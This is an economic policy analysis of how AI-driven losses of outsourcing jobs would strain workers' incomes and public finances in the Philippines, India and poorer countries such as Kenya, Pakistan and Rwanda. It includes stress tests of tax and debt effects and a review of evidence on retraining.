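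The mid-career staff whom IT firms have been dismissing would get more because of their longer service. After ten years at the same pay, the engineer would get about ₹313,000 in retrenchment pay and about ₹361,000 in gratuity, a lump sum that permanent employees earn after five years. Together with the reskilling money, that would last about six months. A graduate who has never had a job gets nothing. When a member of parliament asked about an allowance for unemployed young people, the labour minister pointed to the ESIC scheme for insured workers (Lok Sabha, *Allowance for Unemployed Youth*, 2024).

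India's best-known safety net for people without work is its rural employment guarantee, which a December 2025 law extended from 100 to 125 days a year for each household. It offers unskilled manual work to villagers, but outsourcing workers live mostly in cities. At Karnataka's 2025–26 rate of ₹370 a day, all 125 days would pay ₹46,250, which the engineer used to take home in about 12 days. The guarantee could still help village parents whose son or daughter can no longer send them money.

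### What the pandemic payments showed

In 2020 both governments had to pay very large numbers of people within weeks. Payments were fastest where the government already had a list of people and a working account for each of them, but the lists often contained the wrong people.

| Programme, 2020 | How officials found people | Reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine emergency subsidy, first payment | 4Ps records and lists from local officials | About 17.7 million families | About ₱100 billion |
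| Philippine small-business wage subsidy | Social security and tax records | About 3.1 million workers | About ₱46 billion |
| Philippine unemployment benefit | Workers' own claims | 135,814 people | ₱1.71 billion |
| Indian payments to women | Women's basic bank accounts | About 206 million women | About ₹310 billion |
| Indian provident fund advances, to December | Members' own claims | About 5.7 million claims | About ₹143 billion |

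The Philippine emergency subsidy paid ₱5,000–8,000 a family. 4Ps families with cash cards were paid in early April, soon after Congress approved the programme. Other families waited while local officials drew up lists and handed out cash, which took much of April and May. The second payment continued well into the second half of the year. The welfare department later found hundreds of thousands of duplicate or ineligible names.

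The small-business wage subsidy is a better model for outsourcing workers. Employers applied online, officials checked the names against social security and tax records, and SSS sent the money to bank accounts and e-wallets within about a month. But the subsidy excluded companies that the tax bureau classed as large taxpayers, which included many of the biggest outsourcing employers. A separate one-off payment of ₱5,000 from the labour department reached only about 650,000 workers before its first round of funding ran out.

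Few unemployed Filipinos received the ordinary unemployment benefit in 2020. PTV News' *136,000 SSS members receive P1.71-B unemployment benefits in 2020* reports that the number of claimants rose nine-fold, from 14,895 in 2019 to about 136,000, but official surveys counted 7.3 million unemployed people in April 2020 alone. The year's recipients equalled less than 2% of that number, and their average payment was about ₱12,600. By June 2021 the total since the start of the pandemic had reached only 173,791 people, according to Inquirer Business' *SSS disbursed P 2.35B to jobless members as of June 2021*. Many of the unemployed had never contributed to SSS, and others expected to return to their old jobs. Ulandssekretariatet's *The Philippines Labour Market Profile* (2025) reports that coverage remains low by regional standards.

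Outsourcing workers should do better than that, since nearly all of them have formal jobs. The government can also use SSS records to pay people who haven't filed a claim. It did this during the 2026 oil shock, when it sent ₱2,000 to more than 978,000 households of low-paid employees, according to the welfare department, DSWD. Officials chose people who had a salary credit below ₱20,000, at least one contribution since the start of 2025 and an account registered with SSS. The average outsourcing worker earns too much to have qualified, but the government could quickly raise the pay limit.

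India's payments to women were even faster. The government put ₹500 a month for three months into women's basic bank accounts, which it had promoted since 2014, and the first instalment reached nearly all of these accounts in April 2020. But Pande, Schaner, Troyer Moore and Stacy estimated in *A Majority of India's Poor Women May Miss COVID-19 PMJDY Cash Transfers* (2020) that more than half of poor women had no such account, while many women who were not poor had one.

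Indian employees with formal jobs relied mainly on their savings. The provident fund let members withdraw up to three months' wages, and the average claim was about ₹25,000. ESIC's unemployment relief had reached fewer than 100,000 people by the end of 2021, even though the government had doubled the rate from 25% to 50% of wages. The provident fund is probably the quickest way for India to reach dismissed engineers, because it has their names, employers and bank accounts. So far it has given people early access to their own money. The government could send public money through the same accounts, but it has not set up a benefit to do this.

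### What retraining achieves

Politicians in both countries talk more about retraining than about benefits. In November 2026, the Philippine presidential palace presented retraining as the main response to AI job losses (Ayeng, 2026, *Philippines Pushes Reskilling Amid AI Job Loss Threat*). Randomised trials give little reason to expect retraining to work well enough for that role.

McKenzie's *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (2017) reviews trials of vocational training and finds that it raised employment by an average of 2.3 percentage points. For every 100 people offered a place, two or three found work they would not have found otherwise. If a course costs US$1,000 per person, each extra job costs about US$43,000. Earnings rose by 17% on average, but the estimates varied widely and many were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

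The trial in Turkey is the most useful comparison, because it tested a large national programme with many educated applicants from cities. For *The Impact of Vocational Training for the Unemployed* (2016), Hirshleifer, McKenzie, Almeida and Ridao-Cano assigned 5,902 applicants by lottery and found almost no average effect on employment after a year. Courses from private providers did somewhat better, but that advantage disappeared within three years.

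Some programmes have done better than these averages. Katz, Roth, Hendra and Schaberg's *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) studied American programmes that trained low-paid workers for a particular industry, and found that earnings rose by 12–34%. The programmes screened applicants, taught skills that local employers had asked for and helped with problems such as childcare. Doing this for hundreds of thousands of people is expensive, and it works only if someone can predict which jobs will still exist. Per Scholas, one of the most successful programmes, trained people for IT support jobs, which AI now threatens.

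Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) comes closest to the case of outsourcing workers because it studied Americans who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. The government offered them retraining and longer unemployment benefits. Hyman compared people whose cases went to stricter investigators with people whose cases went to more lenient ones, and found that those who got the help earned about US$50,000 more over ten years, though the annual gain had faded to nothing by the end. Because the benefits and training came together, the result cannot show that training would work without income support. It suggests that dismissed workers need something to live on while they retrain. The Davao agent has enough money for five months, which would run out before a six-month course ended.

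Even successful training may only change who gets a job. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon and colleagues tested job-search help for young French graduates. In areas where more graduates got help, those who did not were less likely to find work, especially where jobs were scarce. If a contact centre in Davao closed and the city retrained all its agents as bookkeepers, many would compete for the same few posts.

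The Philippine labour market is short of good jobs as well as skills. The World Bank finds that 39% of workers already have more education than their jobs require, and that graduates' real wages were flat between 2012 and 2023. Training people for the roughly 100,000 unfilled contact-centre jobs could still work now, although AI may soon do part of that work too. John Kyle Enero of BIEN told Guanzon that outsourcing workers already train constantly, and that this usually leads to a higher productivity target at the same pay.

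### How many people the programmes could train

The Philippine government has committed to training more than 300,000 outsourcing workers, according to People Matters. That is about 16% of the industry's workforce. Leandro Aguirre of the communications ministry admitted that the country is "a bit behind". The OECD's survey of the economy lists the main schemes: short courses from the government's technical training agency, a digital skills programme from the communications ministry, and certificates that the industry association IBPAP offers with Google. IBPAP also provides AI and programming courses with the tech talent platform StackTrek.

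Most of these courses are for people who still have jobs, which makes sense if the work changes gradually. An employer knows which new tasks it needs, pays the trainee's wage and can move the person to those tasks without a break in income. Workers who lost their jobs suddenly would need courses for people without an employer, and the expected gain in employment would be small. If a tenth of the sector's workers, or 189,000 people, lost their jobs and all took a course with the average effect McKenzie found, the courses would put only about 4,300 more of them in work.

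India's FutureSkills Prime, which Nasscom runs with the government, offers technology workers online courses in AI, cybersecurity and similar subjects. About 1.86 million people had signed up by mid-2025, but about 337,000 had completed a course. Even if all of them worked in the technology industry, they would make up less than 6% of its workforce.

The government's much larger vocational scheme, Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana, mostly trains young people for jobs such as retail sales and sewing. India's Comptroller and Auditor General reported in December 2025 that about 41% of the people who earned certificates from its short courses found a placement. The figure is a poor measure of how well the courses work, because some of those people would have found work anyway. The auditor also found blank or invalid bank details for more than 90% of the participants whose records it checked.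 The government could more easily pay a dismissed Bengaluru engineer through the provident fund than through this training scheme.

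## What governments could borrow and a worked stress test

If half of the Philippines' outsourcing jobs disappeared over three years, the treasury would be short by about 0.6% of GDP in the third year. That includes the cost of paying dismissed workers half their old wages for six months. A government that already borrows about 9% of GDP a year, to cover its deficit and repay old debt, could probably borrow the extra 0.6%. But the lost exports would shrink the economy and weaken the peso, and these effects would add several times as much to the debt ratio as the lost income tax and VAT.

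### What limits Philippine borrowing

The national government owed ₱19.95 trillion at the end of October 2026, up 12.7% since the start of the year, according to *十月份政府債務總額升至19.95萬億元* (菲律宾商报, 2026). *Debt-to-GDP ratio hits 22-year high* (Ta-Asan, 2026) puts the debt at 66.9% of GDP at the end of September, up from 63.2% at the end of 2025.

Interest on this debt takes a growing share of revenue. *Mounting interest costs pushed debt service bill to P2.1 trillion* (De Leon) puts the share at 17.3% in 2024 and 19.4% in 2025, when interest came to ₱854 billion. *The price of rising debt* (Sarabia, 2026) reports a share of nearly 21% for the first ten months of 2026. The budget department (DBM) expects the annual interest bill to reach about ₱1.18 trillion by 2028.

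The government also has to borrow to replace old loans as they fall due. It planned to borrow ₱2.68 trillion in 2026, including ₱1.05 trillion to repay principal. If lenders charged one percentage point more on the full ₱2.68 trillion, the extra interest would be about ₱27 billion in the first year. After three years of borrowing the same amount at the higher rate, it would be about ₱80 billion a year, or 0.3% of GDP.

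About two-thirds of the debt is domestic, mostly peso bonds bought by local banks, insurers and pension funds. These lenders have few other places to put large sums of pesos, so they are less likely than foreign investors to pull their money out when there is bad news. The other third is external debt, and from January to October the weaker peso added ₱464 billion (1.6% of GDP) to its value in pesos.

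Whether the debt ratio rises also depends on growth. Economists separate interest from the primary deficit, which is the deficit before interest payments, and write:

New debt ratio = old debt ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth) + primary deficit

Growth here includes inflation, because debt and GDP are both measured in current pesos. The ₱950 billion of interest planned for 2026 was about 5.4% of the debt at the start of the year. If real GDP grows by 5.3% in 2027 and prices rise by 3.8%, the government can run a primary deficit of about 2.4% of GDP without raising the debt ratio. If growth including inflation is only 6%, the limit drops to 0.4% of GDP.

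The primary deficit is probably above both limits. The total deficit was ₱1.29 trillion in the first ten months of 2026, 16.6% more than a year earlier (Inosante, 2026, *Budget surplus widens to P13.7 billion in October*). If November and December repeat last year's pattern, the full-year deficit will be about 6% of GDP, or nearly 3% excluding interest payments. The government had planned for a total deficit of 5.3% of GDP. In August, AMRO still expected the deficit to narrow because public investment had fallen sharply.

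### What the IMF and the rating agencies think

The IMF cut its 2026 growth forecast for the Philippines from 3.4% to 2.7% in its annual review of the economy (the Article IV consultation), which the press reported on 3 December. That would be the slowest growth since 2009 outside the pandemic (Magsaysay, 2026, *Phl growth seen at 17-year low as IMF cuts forecast*). The IMF blames a sharp fall in public investment after the flood-control scandal, a weak property market and the war's effect on energy and food prices. It raised its 2027 forecast from 5.0% to 5.3%, partly because the economy will be recovering from a lower base, and called the government's response "appropriate".

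The IMF was more confident a year earlier. Its *Philippines 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) found a low risk that the government would have trouble paying its debts. It projected economic growth of 5.8% in 2026 and a fall in national government debt from 62.7% of GDP at the end of 2026 to about 60% by 2030. The debt ratio is now about four percentage points above the 62.7% projection, even though outsourcing revenue kept growing throughout. The government would therefore enter an AI shock with less room to borrow than the IMF had expected.

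By April 2026 the IMF was already less comfortable with the Philippines' finances. Krishna Srinivasan, who runs its Asia-Pacific department, said there was "not much by way of fiscal buffers" and urged the government to aim its help at the people who most needed it (Manila Bulletin, *IMF flags vanishing fiscal space as Philippine debt levels climb*, 2026). General government debt, the IMF's preferred measure, was lower, at a projected 60.2% of GDP for 2026, mainly because it excludes bonds that one part of government owes to another. The ratio was 37–38% before the pandemic.

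Rating agencies summarise such judgements in a grade, and many pension funds and insurers may hold only bonds graded BBB− or better. S&P rated the Philippines BBB+ at the end of 2025, two steps above that minimum. A single downgrade would not force those funds to sell, but it would probably make borrowing more expensive. Ta-Asan (2026), in *S&P cuts Philippines growth outlook to 4.1% in 2026*, reports that by June the agency had sharply lowered its growth forecast because of weak consumer demand, less infrastructure spending and high energy prices. The IMF's latest figure is well below even that.

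### Why India can carry more debt

India's central and state governments together owe about 80% of GDP, and the central government's interest bill is much heavier than the Philippines'. The 2026–27 budget set aside about ₹14 trillion for interest, roughly 40% of the revenue the central government keeps after giving the states their share. The government aimed for a deficit of 4.3% of GDP and central government debt of 55.6% of GDP, but it set those targets before the war began, so the actual figures may be worse.

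India can manage this partly because it owes nearly all of the money in rupees to lenders at home. Less than 5% of the central government's debt is external. Indian banks must keep 18% of their deposits in government bonds and similar assets, which guarantees buyers for the government's debt. A 10% rise in the dollar would add only about 0.2–0.3% of GDP to India's central government debt, compared with 2.2% in the Philippines. S&P raised India's rating from BBB− to BBB in August 2025, citing strong growth and the government's progress in cutting its deficit.

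Indian states have less freedom to borrow than the central government, which normally limits each state's borrowing to about 3% of the state's own GDP. If engineers in Karnataka spent less and bought fewer flats, the state would lose GST and stamp duty revenue, and it might have to cut services even while the central government could still borrow.

### Half of the Philippine jobs in three years

This stress test is deliberately severe. It compares the public finances with what they would have been if outsourcing had stayed the same size, and it makes these assumptions:

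- **Jobs:** The sector loses 945,000 of its 1.89 million jobs, a third of them at the start of each year. Nobody who leaves finds another registered job.
- **Workers' taxes:** Each worker earns the 2021 average of ₱440,411 and pays the income tax, VAT and contributions worked out earlier for the Davao agent.
- **Exports:** Half of the central bank's US$33.5 billion disappears. That is 3.4% of GDP, and about three-quarters of it would have stayed in the country.
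- **Profit tax:** Half of the lost sales belonged to firms on the 5% special rate, which pay about 1.75% of revenue. The other firms paid nothing.
- **Knock-on losses:** The spending multiplier is 1.5, so each peso of domestic income that outsourcing stops providing costs other people another half a peso. The treasury collects 14.5% of their lost income in tax.
- **Income support:** Each dismissed worker receives half of the old wage for six months, or ₱110,100.
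- **GDP:** Annual GDP is ₱29.4 trillion, which is the figure implied by the debt and the debt ratio in September 2026.

| Third year | How it is calculated | ₱ billion | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax | 945,000 × ₱18,500 | 17.5 | 0.06% |
| VAT | 945,000 × ₱19,900 | 18.8 | 0.06% |
| Profit tax | 0.875% of ₱1 trillion in sales | 8.7 | 0.03% |
| Tax on other people's lost income | 14.5% of 2.4% of GDP | 101.4 | 0.34% |
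| Income support | 315,000 × ₱110,100 | 34.7 | 0.12% |
| **Cost to the treasury** | | **181.1** | **0.62%** |
| Social contributions | 945,000 × ₱86,100 | 81.4 | 0.28% |
| **Cost to the public sector** | | **262.5** | **0.89%** |

The fourth line is the tax lost when landlords, canteen owners, suppliers and their staff earn less. Domestic income falls directly by 2.5% of GDP, and the multiplier raises that to 3.8%. The first two lines already cover the dismissed workers' own pay, which is 1.4% of GDP. The remaining 2.4% is the income these other groups lose. Many of them pay less tax than average, so this line may be too high.

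The first two lines may be too low. If pay has risen by a fifth since 2021, more of it falls into higher tax bands, and the lost income tax and VAT come to about ₱53 billion instead of ₱36 billion. DOF puts total VAT collection for 2025 at ₱1.39 trillion, which suggests that consumers pay a somewhat higher effective rate than the test assumes. Using that higher rate would add about ₱5 billion to the loss. But if the official survey's much smaller count of workers is right, the lost income tax and VAT would be only about ₱16 billion.

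Contributions are on a separate line because they go to the social insurance funds. By law, the government is responsible for the solvency of the Social Security System, so the treasury might eventually have to cover part of the shortfall.

### Why the tax figures give false comfort

The direct loss of income tax and VAT is 0.12% of GDP, while the loss of exports is 3.4%, nearly 30 times as much. If outsourcing exports equal 8% of GDP, as Schwellnus estimates, the export loss would be 4%. Even after subtracting the fall in imports and the money that would have left the country anyway, the net loss of foreign exchange is about 1.7% of GDP, 14 times the direct tax loss.

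A finance ministry that prepared only for the lost income tax and VAT would therefore prepare for the smallest part of the problem. The debt ratio shows this more clearly. Over the three years, the treasury would borrow about ₱397 billion to cover lost revenue and income support, before interest. GDP would end up about 4.3% smaller than otherwise, including the vanished profits of foreign owners. If the dollar also became 10% more expensive, the debt ratio would rise from 66.9% to about 73.6%:

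| Cause | Rise in the debt ratio |
|---|---|
| Borrowing for lost revenue and income support | 1.4 points |
| Smaller GDP | 3.0 points |
| More expensive foreign debt | 2.3 points |
| **Total** | **6.7 points** |

The actual increase could be smaller, because a weaker peso also raises prices and therefore GDP in pesos. It could be larger if lenders lost confidence. If interest rates on new borrowing were one percentage point higher for three years, the government would spend about ₱24 of every ₱100 of revenue on interest, compared with ₱21 now. The extra spending comes from the higher rates, interest on the extra debt, and the higher peso cost of interest owed in foreign currency.

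That would be painful, but the Philippines has been through worse. In 2004 interest took about 37% of revenue, and President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo declared a fiscal crisis. The government did not default, but it had to raise taxes and hold down spending for several years, and it could not have afforded generous help for laid-off workers at the same time.

### How much the assumptions matter

The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The rows on new jobs leave the cost of income support unchanged.

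| Assumption | Fall in GDP by the third year | Treasury cost in the worst of the three years |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 4.3% | 0.62% of GDP |
| All the jobs go in the first year | 4.3% | 0.85% |
| The jobs go evenly over ten years | 1.3% | 0.18% |
| Half the workers find factory jobs | 3.8% | 0.58% |
| Half find jobs at their old pay | 3.2% | 0.50% |
| Multiplier of 1 | 3.0% | 0.43% |
| Multiplier of 2 | 5.5% | 0.80% |
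| All the jobs go in the first year, with a multiplier of 2 | 5.5% | 1.04% |

The speed of the job losses makes the biggest difference. If the same number of jobs disappeared over ten years, the third-year cost would be less than a third of the cost in the main test, and the government would have time to find other revenue. If they all disappeared at once, the government would have to pay ₱104 billion in income support in a single year.

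Factory jobs help the workers far more than they help the treasury. Because these jobs bring in little tax, moving half of the workers into them reduces the treasury's cost by only 0.04% of GDP, though the social insurance funds would recover about ₱19 billion a year in contributions. A government that measured success by how many people were back in work would overestimate how much revenue it had recovered.

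The multiplier is the hardest assumption to check. U and colleagues call outsourcing's multiplier relatively high, which makes 1.5 a reasonable starting point, but the true figure would depend on how the government and the central bank responded. Income support would keep some of the spending going, while raising interest rates to defend the peso would reduce spending.

None of these cases would bankrupt the government by itself. In the main test, annual growth would be about 1.4 percentage points lower for three years. That would still leave growth of nearly 4% if it were otherwise 5.3%, but only 1.3% if it were otherwise 2.7%, which is probably less than the working-age population needs. The same job losses would therefore be much more dangerous before the recovery the IMF expects in 2027.

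### The same test for India

Suppose India lost half of its 5.9 million technology jobs over three years, and each worker earned ₹15 lakh, like the Bengaluru engineer. That is probably more than the average worker earns, so the tax and benefit figures are closer to an upper limit. Suppose also that GDP is ₹380 trillion, that lost exports are half of US$225 billion, or about 3% of GDP, and that the multiplier is again 1.5.

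| Third year, central and state governments | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Income tax and GST | 0.13% |
| Profit tax | 0.10% |
| Tax on other people's lost income | 0.40% |
| Half of wages for six months | 0.10% |
| **Total** | **0.73%** |

India's direct tax loss is about the same share of GDP as the Philippines'. Profit tax makes up more of it, because India has mostly ended its tax holidays and the test assumes that firms earn the 15.5% margin in the safe-harbour rule. The tax lost when other people's incomes fall is also higher, because India's central and state governments together collect about 18% of GDP.

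India would find the shortfall easier to finance because it borrows in rupees from domestic lenders. But it has less room in its budget, because so much of the central government's revenue already goes on interest. It also has no benefit like the one in the test, which pays half of the old wage for six months. For a worker who earned ₹15 lakh a year, that would be ₹375,000, nearly twice what the engineer with three years' service would receive from all existing sources, including personal savings.

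### The risk of cutting spending in a slump

A government whose revenue falls may try to cut spending by the same amount. *BBM should adopt an austerity budget* (Go, 2026) reports that Jose Cuisia Jr., a former central bank governor, wants President Marcos to do this now. Cuisia considers a deficit of 3% of GDP prudent, about half the current level. The case for cutting is that lenders may lose patience, and a government that waits until they do will have to cut more and faster.

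But cuts also reduce GDP and tax revenue. Suppose the government cuts ₱100 of spending and the multiplier is m. GDP falls by m × ₱100, and the treasury loses 14.5% of that in tax. With debt at 66.9% of GDP, the cut lowers the debt ratio in the first year only if m is less than 1 ÷ (0.145 + 0.669), or about 1.2. Above that, the cut raises the ratio at first, though it can still lower it later if GDP recovers. Multipliers in open economies with floating currencies are often below 1, because some of the spending goes on imports. They tend to be higher in a slump, and for spending on people who would otherwise have to stop buying necessities.

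Recent experience in the Philippines is a warning about restraining spending. The IMF judged that spending restraint worth about 1% of GDP contributed to slower growth in 2025. Public investment fell further in 2026 while officials reviewed projects for corruption. Growth dropped to 2.1% in the third quarter and the deficit still widened, but the war and the weaker peso also contributed, so the effect of lower spending is hard to isolate.

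The government would also have limited choice over what to cut. The IMF expected public pay, interest and the local governments' share of tax to take up well over half of national spending in 2026. That local share is based on tax collected three years earlier, so if revenue fell in 2028, the national government could not reduce its payments to local governments in response until 2031. Most of the immediate cuts would therefore fall on roads, schools and social programmes, including the programmes that dismissed workers need.

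Other advisers recommend cutting the deficit more selectively. The OECD wanted the government to reduce the deficit faster in 2026 but keep infrastructure investment at around 5% of GDP, according to Inquirer's *OECD keeps 5.1% PH GDP growth forecast for 2026*. AMRO wants the government to restore well-run infrastructure projects during the downturn while keeping its plan to reduce the deficit over several years. In an outsourcing shock, the same approach would mean paying temporary income support and finding the savings later. This depends on lenders believing that the savings will come, and a government that missed its deficit target in 2026 may find it harder to convince them.

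### Whether revenue reform is worthwhile in any case

The strongest reason to raise more revenue now is that the Philippines already needs it. A reform worth 1% of GDP would bring in about ₱294 billion a year. If AI removed half of the outsourcing jobs, this revenue would cover the treasury's cost in the main test with about ₱110 billion to spare. If the jobs stayed, the government could use the revenue to borrow less, and at an interest rate of 6.5%, each ₱294 billion not borrowed would save about ₱19 billion a year in interest.

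Tax reform takes years, so the government cannot wait for conclusive job figures before starting it. It got out of the 2004 crisis partly by extending VAT to more goods and services in 2005 and raising the rate from 10% to 12% in 2006. By 2007, interest payments took up about a quarter of revenue.

The IMF lists many tax options besides VAT: higher taxes on sugary drinks and coal, new taxes on online gambling and unhealthy packaged food, and a charge on road users. It also suggests making soldiers and police contribute to their own pensions. Those pensions cost 0.5% of GDP in 2024, almost double the share in 2018. In late 2025 officials told the IMF that they saw no scope for the pension reform and planned few new taxes. The later ProGRESS package would raise a net ₱48 billion a year, about a quarter of the treasury's cost in the main test.

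Higher taxes reduce spending in the economy, though the IMF says they usually do less damage than spending cuts. Extending VAT when inflation is already high would hurt poor families unless the government compensated them first. Voters who have watched the flood-control scandal may also doubt that the government would spend the money well.

More importantly, taxes collected in pesos do not replace lost dollars. They can reassure lenders and reduce imports a little, but they can pay for oil or foreign debt only if someone will sell dollars for pesos. Reform would therefore deal with the 0.62% of GDP in the stress test much better than with the 3.4%.

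Congress could lower the risk to growth by passing the reform now and phasing in the larger tax increases from 2028, after the recovery the IMF forecasts. Lenders would see the future revenue written into law, and households would not face the full increase during a slump. If outsourcing collapsed before then, Congress could delay a stage, but it should set the conditions for a delay in advance, because some people will argue every year that it is the wrong time to raise taxes.

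## Poorer countries that sell few services or hoped to start

Most poor countries sell so little outsourced service work that losing it would not open a large gap in this year's budget. AI mainly threatens work they do not yet have, and the tax and dollars it would have brought. But a loss of the same size would be harder for these governments to manage than for the Philippines or India, because they are less able to raise revenue, borrow and get money to people.

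### Kenya's million jobs

In 2024 Kenya's Office of the President announced a goal of at least a million digital workers within five years. Mahandara and Onyango report that the Cabinet has since approved a policy to promote outsourcing. Nearly a million Kenyans leave school or university each year, and only about 300,000 of them find formal jobs. A million new jobs over five years would employ more than a quarter of those who do not.

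Kenya's target of a million outsourcing jobs by 2028 was ambitious even without AI. Outsource Accelerator's *Kenya's BPO sector to create 1Mn jobs by 2028* quotes the industry association saying that outsourcing firms earned over US$400 million a year, a figure probably from about 2023, and had been growing by 20% annually. If each worker brought in US$20,100, as in Philippine contact centres, employing a million would require sales of about US$20 billion, fifty times as much. Five more years of 20% growth would have raised sales to only about US$1 billion.

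Kenya's likely loss is therefore real but much smaller than the million jobs. If AI had held sales at US$400 million for those five years, the country would have missed about US$1.6 billion in sales in total. No company would have dismissed anyone and tax receipts would not have fallen, so the treasury would have noticed only if it had already counted on the extra money.

Outsourcing firms in Kenya were still planning to expand in 2026. *Kenya Launches Outsourcing Alliance to Target 100,000 Digital Jobs* (Lokossou, 2026) reports that four large operators had formed an alliance aiming to create 100,000 jobs. *Why local BPO sector stands out among its regional peers* (Kamau, 2026) describes Kenyan firms moving from call centres into software, accounting and data analysis.

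But a young industry can depend heavily on one client. The outsourcing firm Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Kenya after Meta ended a contract for content moderation and data labelling (Nzomo, 2026, *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract*). A client that switched to AI could cause the same damage just as quickly, though the Sama case is not evidence that AI took over the work.

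### What Pakistan and Rwanda could lose

Pakistan already earns a good deal from this work. Its exports of information and communication technology (ICT) services rose 20.6% to a record US$4.6 billion in the financial year to June 2026, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *Pakistan’s ICT export earnings hit record $4.6bn in FY2025-26* (2026). That was almost 46% of the country's services exports, The Express Tribune (2026) reports. In June, IT made up about 11.7% of total exports (Nukta, 2026).

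Pakistan's exports from call centres and other BPO were worth US$328 million in 2024–25, according to *AI threatens $3b outsourcing pillar* (Ahmed, 2026). That is about 9% of the US$3.8 billion of ICT exports that the State Bank of Pakistan's *Statistical Bulletin* (2025) records for that year. Freelancers earn much more, bringing in over US$1 billion between July 2025 and May 2026, according to *IT exports hit record at $4.18b* (Mufti, 2026).

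Ahmed counts nearly a million freelancers, so their earnings averaged only about US$1,000 each. If Kenya's million digital workers earned that little, they would bring in about US$1 billion a year instead of US$20 billion. A government that counts "digital jobs" without checking what they pay could badly overestimate the tax revenue from them.

Freelance work is also easy for clients to cancel. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of jobs outsourced to developing countries on one large online platform fell by 39% in 2025, with the biggest losses in work that AI can easily do. If Pakistani freelancers' earnings fell by the same proportion, the country would lose about US$400 million a year, more than its call centres and BPO firms earned in 2024–25. Pakistan's export figures show no comparable fall so far. The platform's figure counts jobs rather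 than earnings, and other platforms may have done better.

Losing these dollars could hurt Pakistan more than losing the same amount in textile sales, because digital services need few imported materials and little energy, as Ahmed points out. The country's ICT exports exceeded its ICT imports by US$3.9 billion in 2025–26, which implies imports of only about US$700 million. Those imports would rise if Pakistani firms began paying foreign companies for AI, so the surplus could shrink even if exports did not fall.

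Rwanda, formally a low-income country, stands to lose more in planned service sales than in existing ones. Cheng (2025) recounts in *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* that Rwanda set out in 2013 to become the "Singapore of Africa", building internet infrastructure to attract foreign firms that would hire people remotely. If those firms buy AI instead, the government will have spent the money without getting those jobs. The infrastructure would still have some benefit, since schools and clinics can use the same connections.

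| Country | Size of the industry | What AI puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | US$4.6 billion of ICT exports in 2025–26 | Dollars it already earns, many of them through freelancers |
| Kenya | Over US$400 million of BPO revenue in about 2023 | Formal jobs for future school-leavers and graduates |
| Rwanda | Part of the 0.2% of world digital exports that the 44 least-developed countries supply | The return on its investment in internet access |

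### Why the same loss is harder to bear

In low- and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than ten people, and more than half work for themselves, according to the World Bank. Few of them have an employer that could withhold tax from their pay. A call-centre job on a registered payroll therefore matters more to the treasury than it would in a country where payroll jobs are common. Pakistan's freelancers have no such employer either, so the country can gain a lot of export revenue without gaining many taxpayers it can easily reach.

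Kenya's National Treasury's *2026 Budget Policy Statement* (2026) sets out a plan to reduce the deficit mainly by raising more revenue at home. Without the tax revenue that new outsourcing payrolls would have brought in, the government has to collect more from the people and companies that already pay tax, or tax more of what everyone buys. If it borrowed instead, the deficit would fall by less than planned.

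A government may borrow dollars to build broadband, expecting outsourcing firms to earn the dollars needed to repay the loan. It still owes the money if the firms never come. Cheap official loans can ease this problem, but the government must repay those too.

Paying the people affected would be harder in these countries than in the Philippines, which could at least use its social security records to find dismissed agents. The World Bank describes social insurance coverage in developing countries as generally low, and many freelancers will have no contribution record.

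AI is not yet a good substitute for such records. In Bangladesh, an AI system that used mobile phone data identified poor households less accurately than traditional methods did.

### How the World Bank measures automation risk

The World Development Report estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income ones. It could assist workers in another 16.2% of jobs in the poorer group. These estimates use a method that Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026), in *Disruption without Dividend*, set out for the International Labour Organization (ILO):

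1. Researchers at the ILO and a Polish research institute took nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations. They scored how feasible it would be for generative AI to do each one, using a survey of 1,640 workers, experts' judgements and an AI model.
2. They calculated each occupation's average score and how much the scores of its tasks varied.
3. They classed an occupation as at risk of automation if its average was high and its tasks had similar scores. If the average was lower and the scores varied widely, they assumed AI would do some tasks while a person did the rest.
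4. Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler used labour-force data to find how many people in each country work in each occupation.

The share of jobs at risk is then simply:

Share at risk = workers in high-risk occupations ÷ all workers

Each occupation has the same score in every country, so the gap between 4.5% and 14.2% comes from the mix of jobs. Suppose payroll clerk were the only job AI could do, and it could do that job equally well in two countries. If clerks make up 15% of workers in the first country and 4% in the second, those are the shares at risk. The second country looks safer only because more of its people farm, drive or sell things in markets.

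The 4.5% figure is a rough estimate. The researchers had detailed surveys of individual workers for only 50 countries, and filled in missing detail for the others from similar countries. The figure also depends on the cutoff for counting an occupation as exposed to AI. The World Bank counts about a quarter of occupations as exposed, and says that studies using the middle-ranked occupation as the cutoff find much higher shares. The 4.5% is therefore hard to compare with Cucio and Hennig's estimate that 14% of Philippine workers hold jobs AI could do largely without them.

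Polish tasks may also be a poor guide to work elsewhere. Gmyrek and colleagues compared skills surveys from 46 countries and found that workers in developing countries do much less analytical work than people with the same job titles in rich ones. That suggests the method overstates AI's effect in poorer countries. But the scores date from 2025, and AI can do more now.

### How a low average can hide a large loss

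The Philippine outsourcing industry employs 3.7% of the country's workers. If AI eliminated all those jobs, the share of jobs lost would still be below the 4.5% average, but the country would lose about a fifth of its foreign currency earnings. The average counts a call-centre agent and a subsistence farmer equally, although the agent brings in far more export revenue and tax.

Information technology, finance and professional services provided only 2% of Kenya's jobs but 19% of its economic growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank. Not all of that work is for foreign clients, but it shows how much a poor country's growth can depend on a small number of skilled workers.

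Gmyrek and colleagues find that fewer than 3% of workers in low-income countries hold jobs at risk of automation. But the office jobs at risk make up a disproportionate share of the good jobs in these countries, and in today's rich countries such jobs helped many women into paid work. The researchers warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which AI closes off these careers before poor countries can create them. Graduates in low-income countries are almost as exposed as those in rich ones, with 32.5% holding jobs that AI could automate or assist with, compared with 37.7%.

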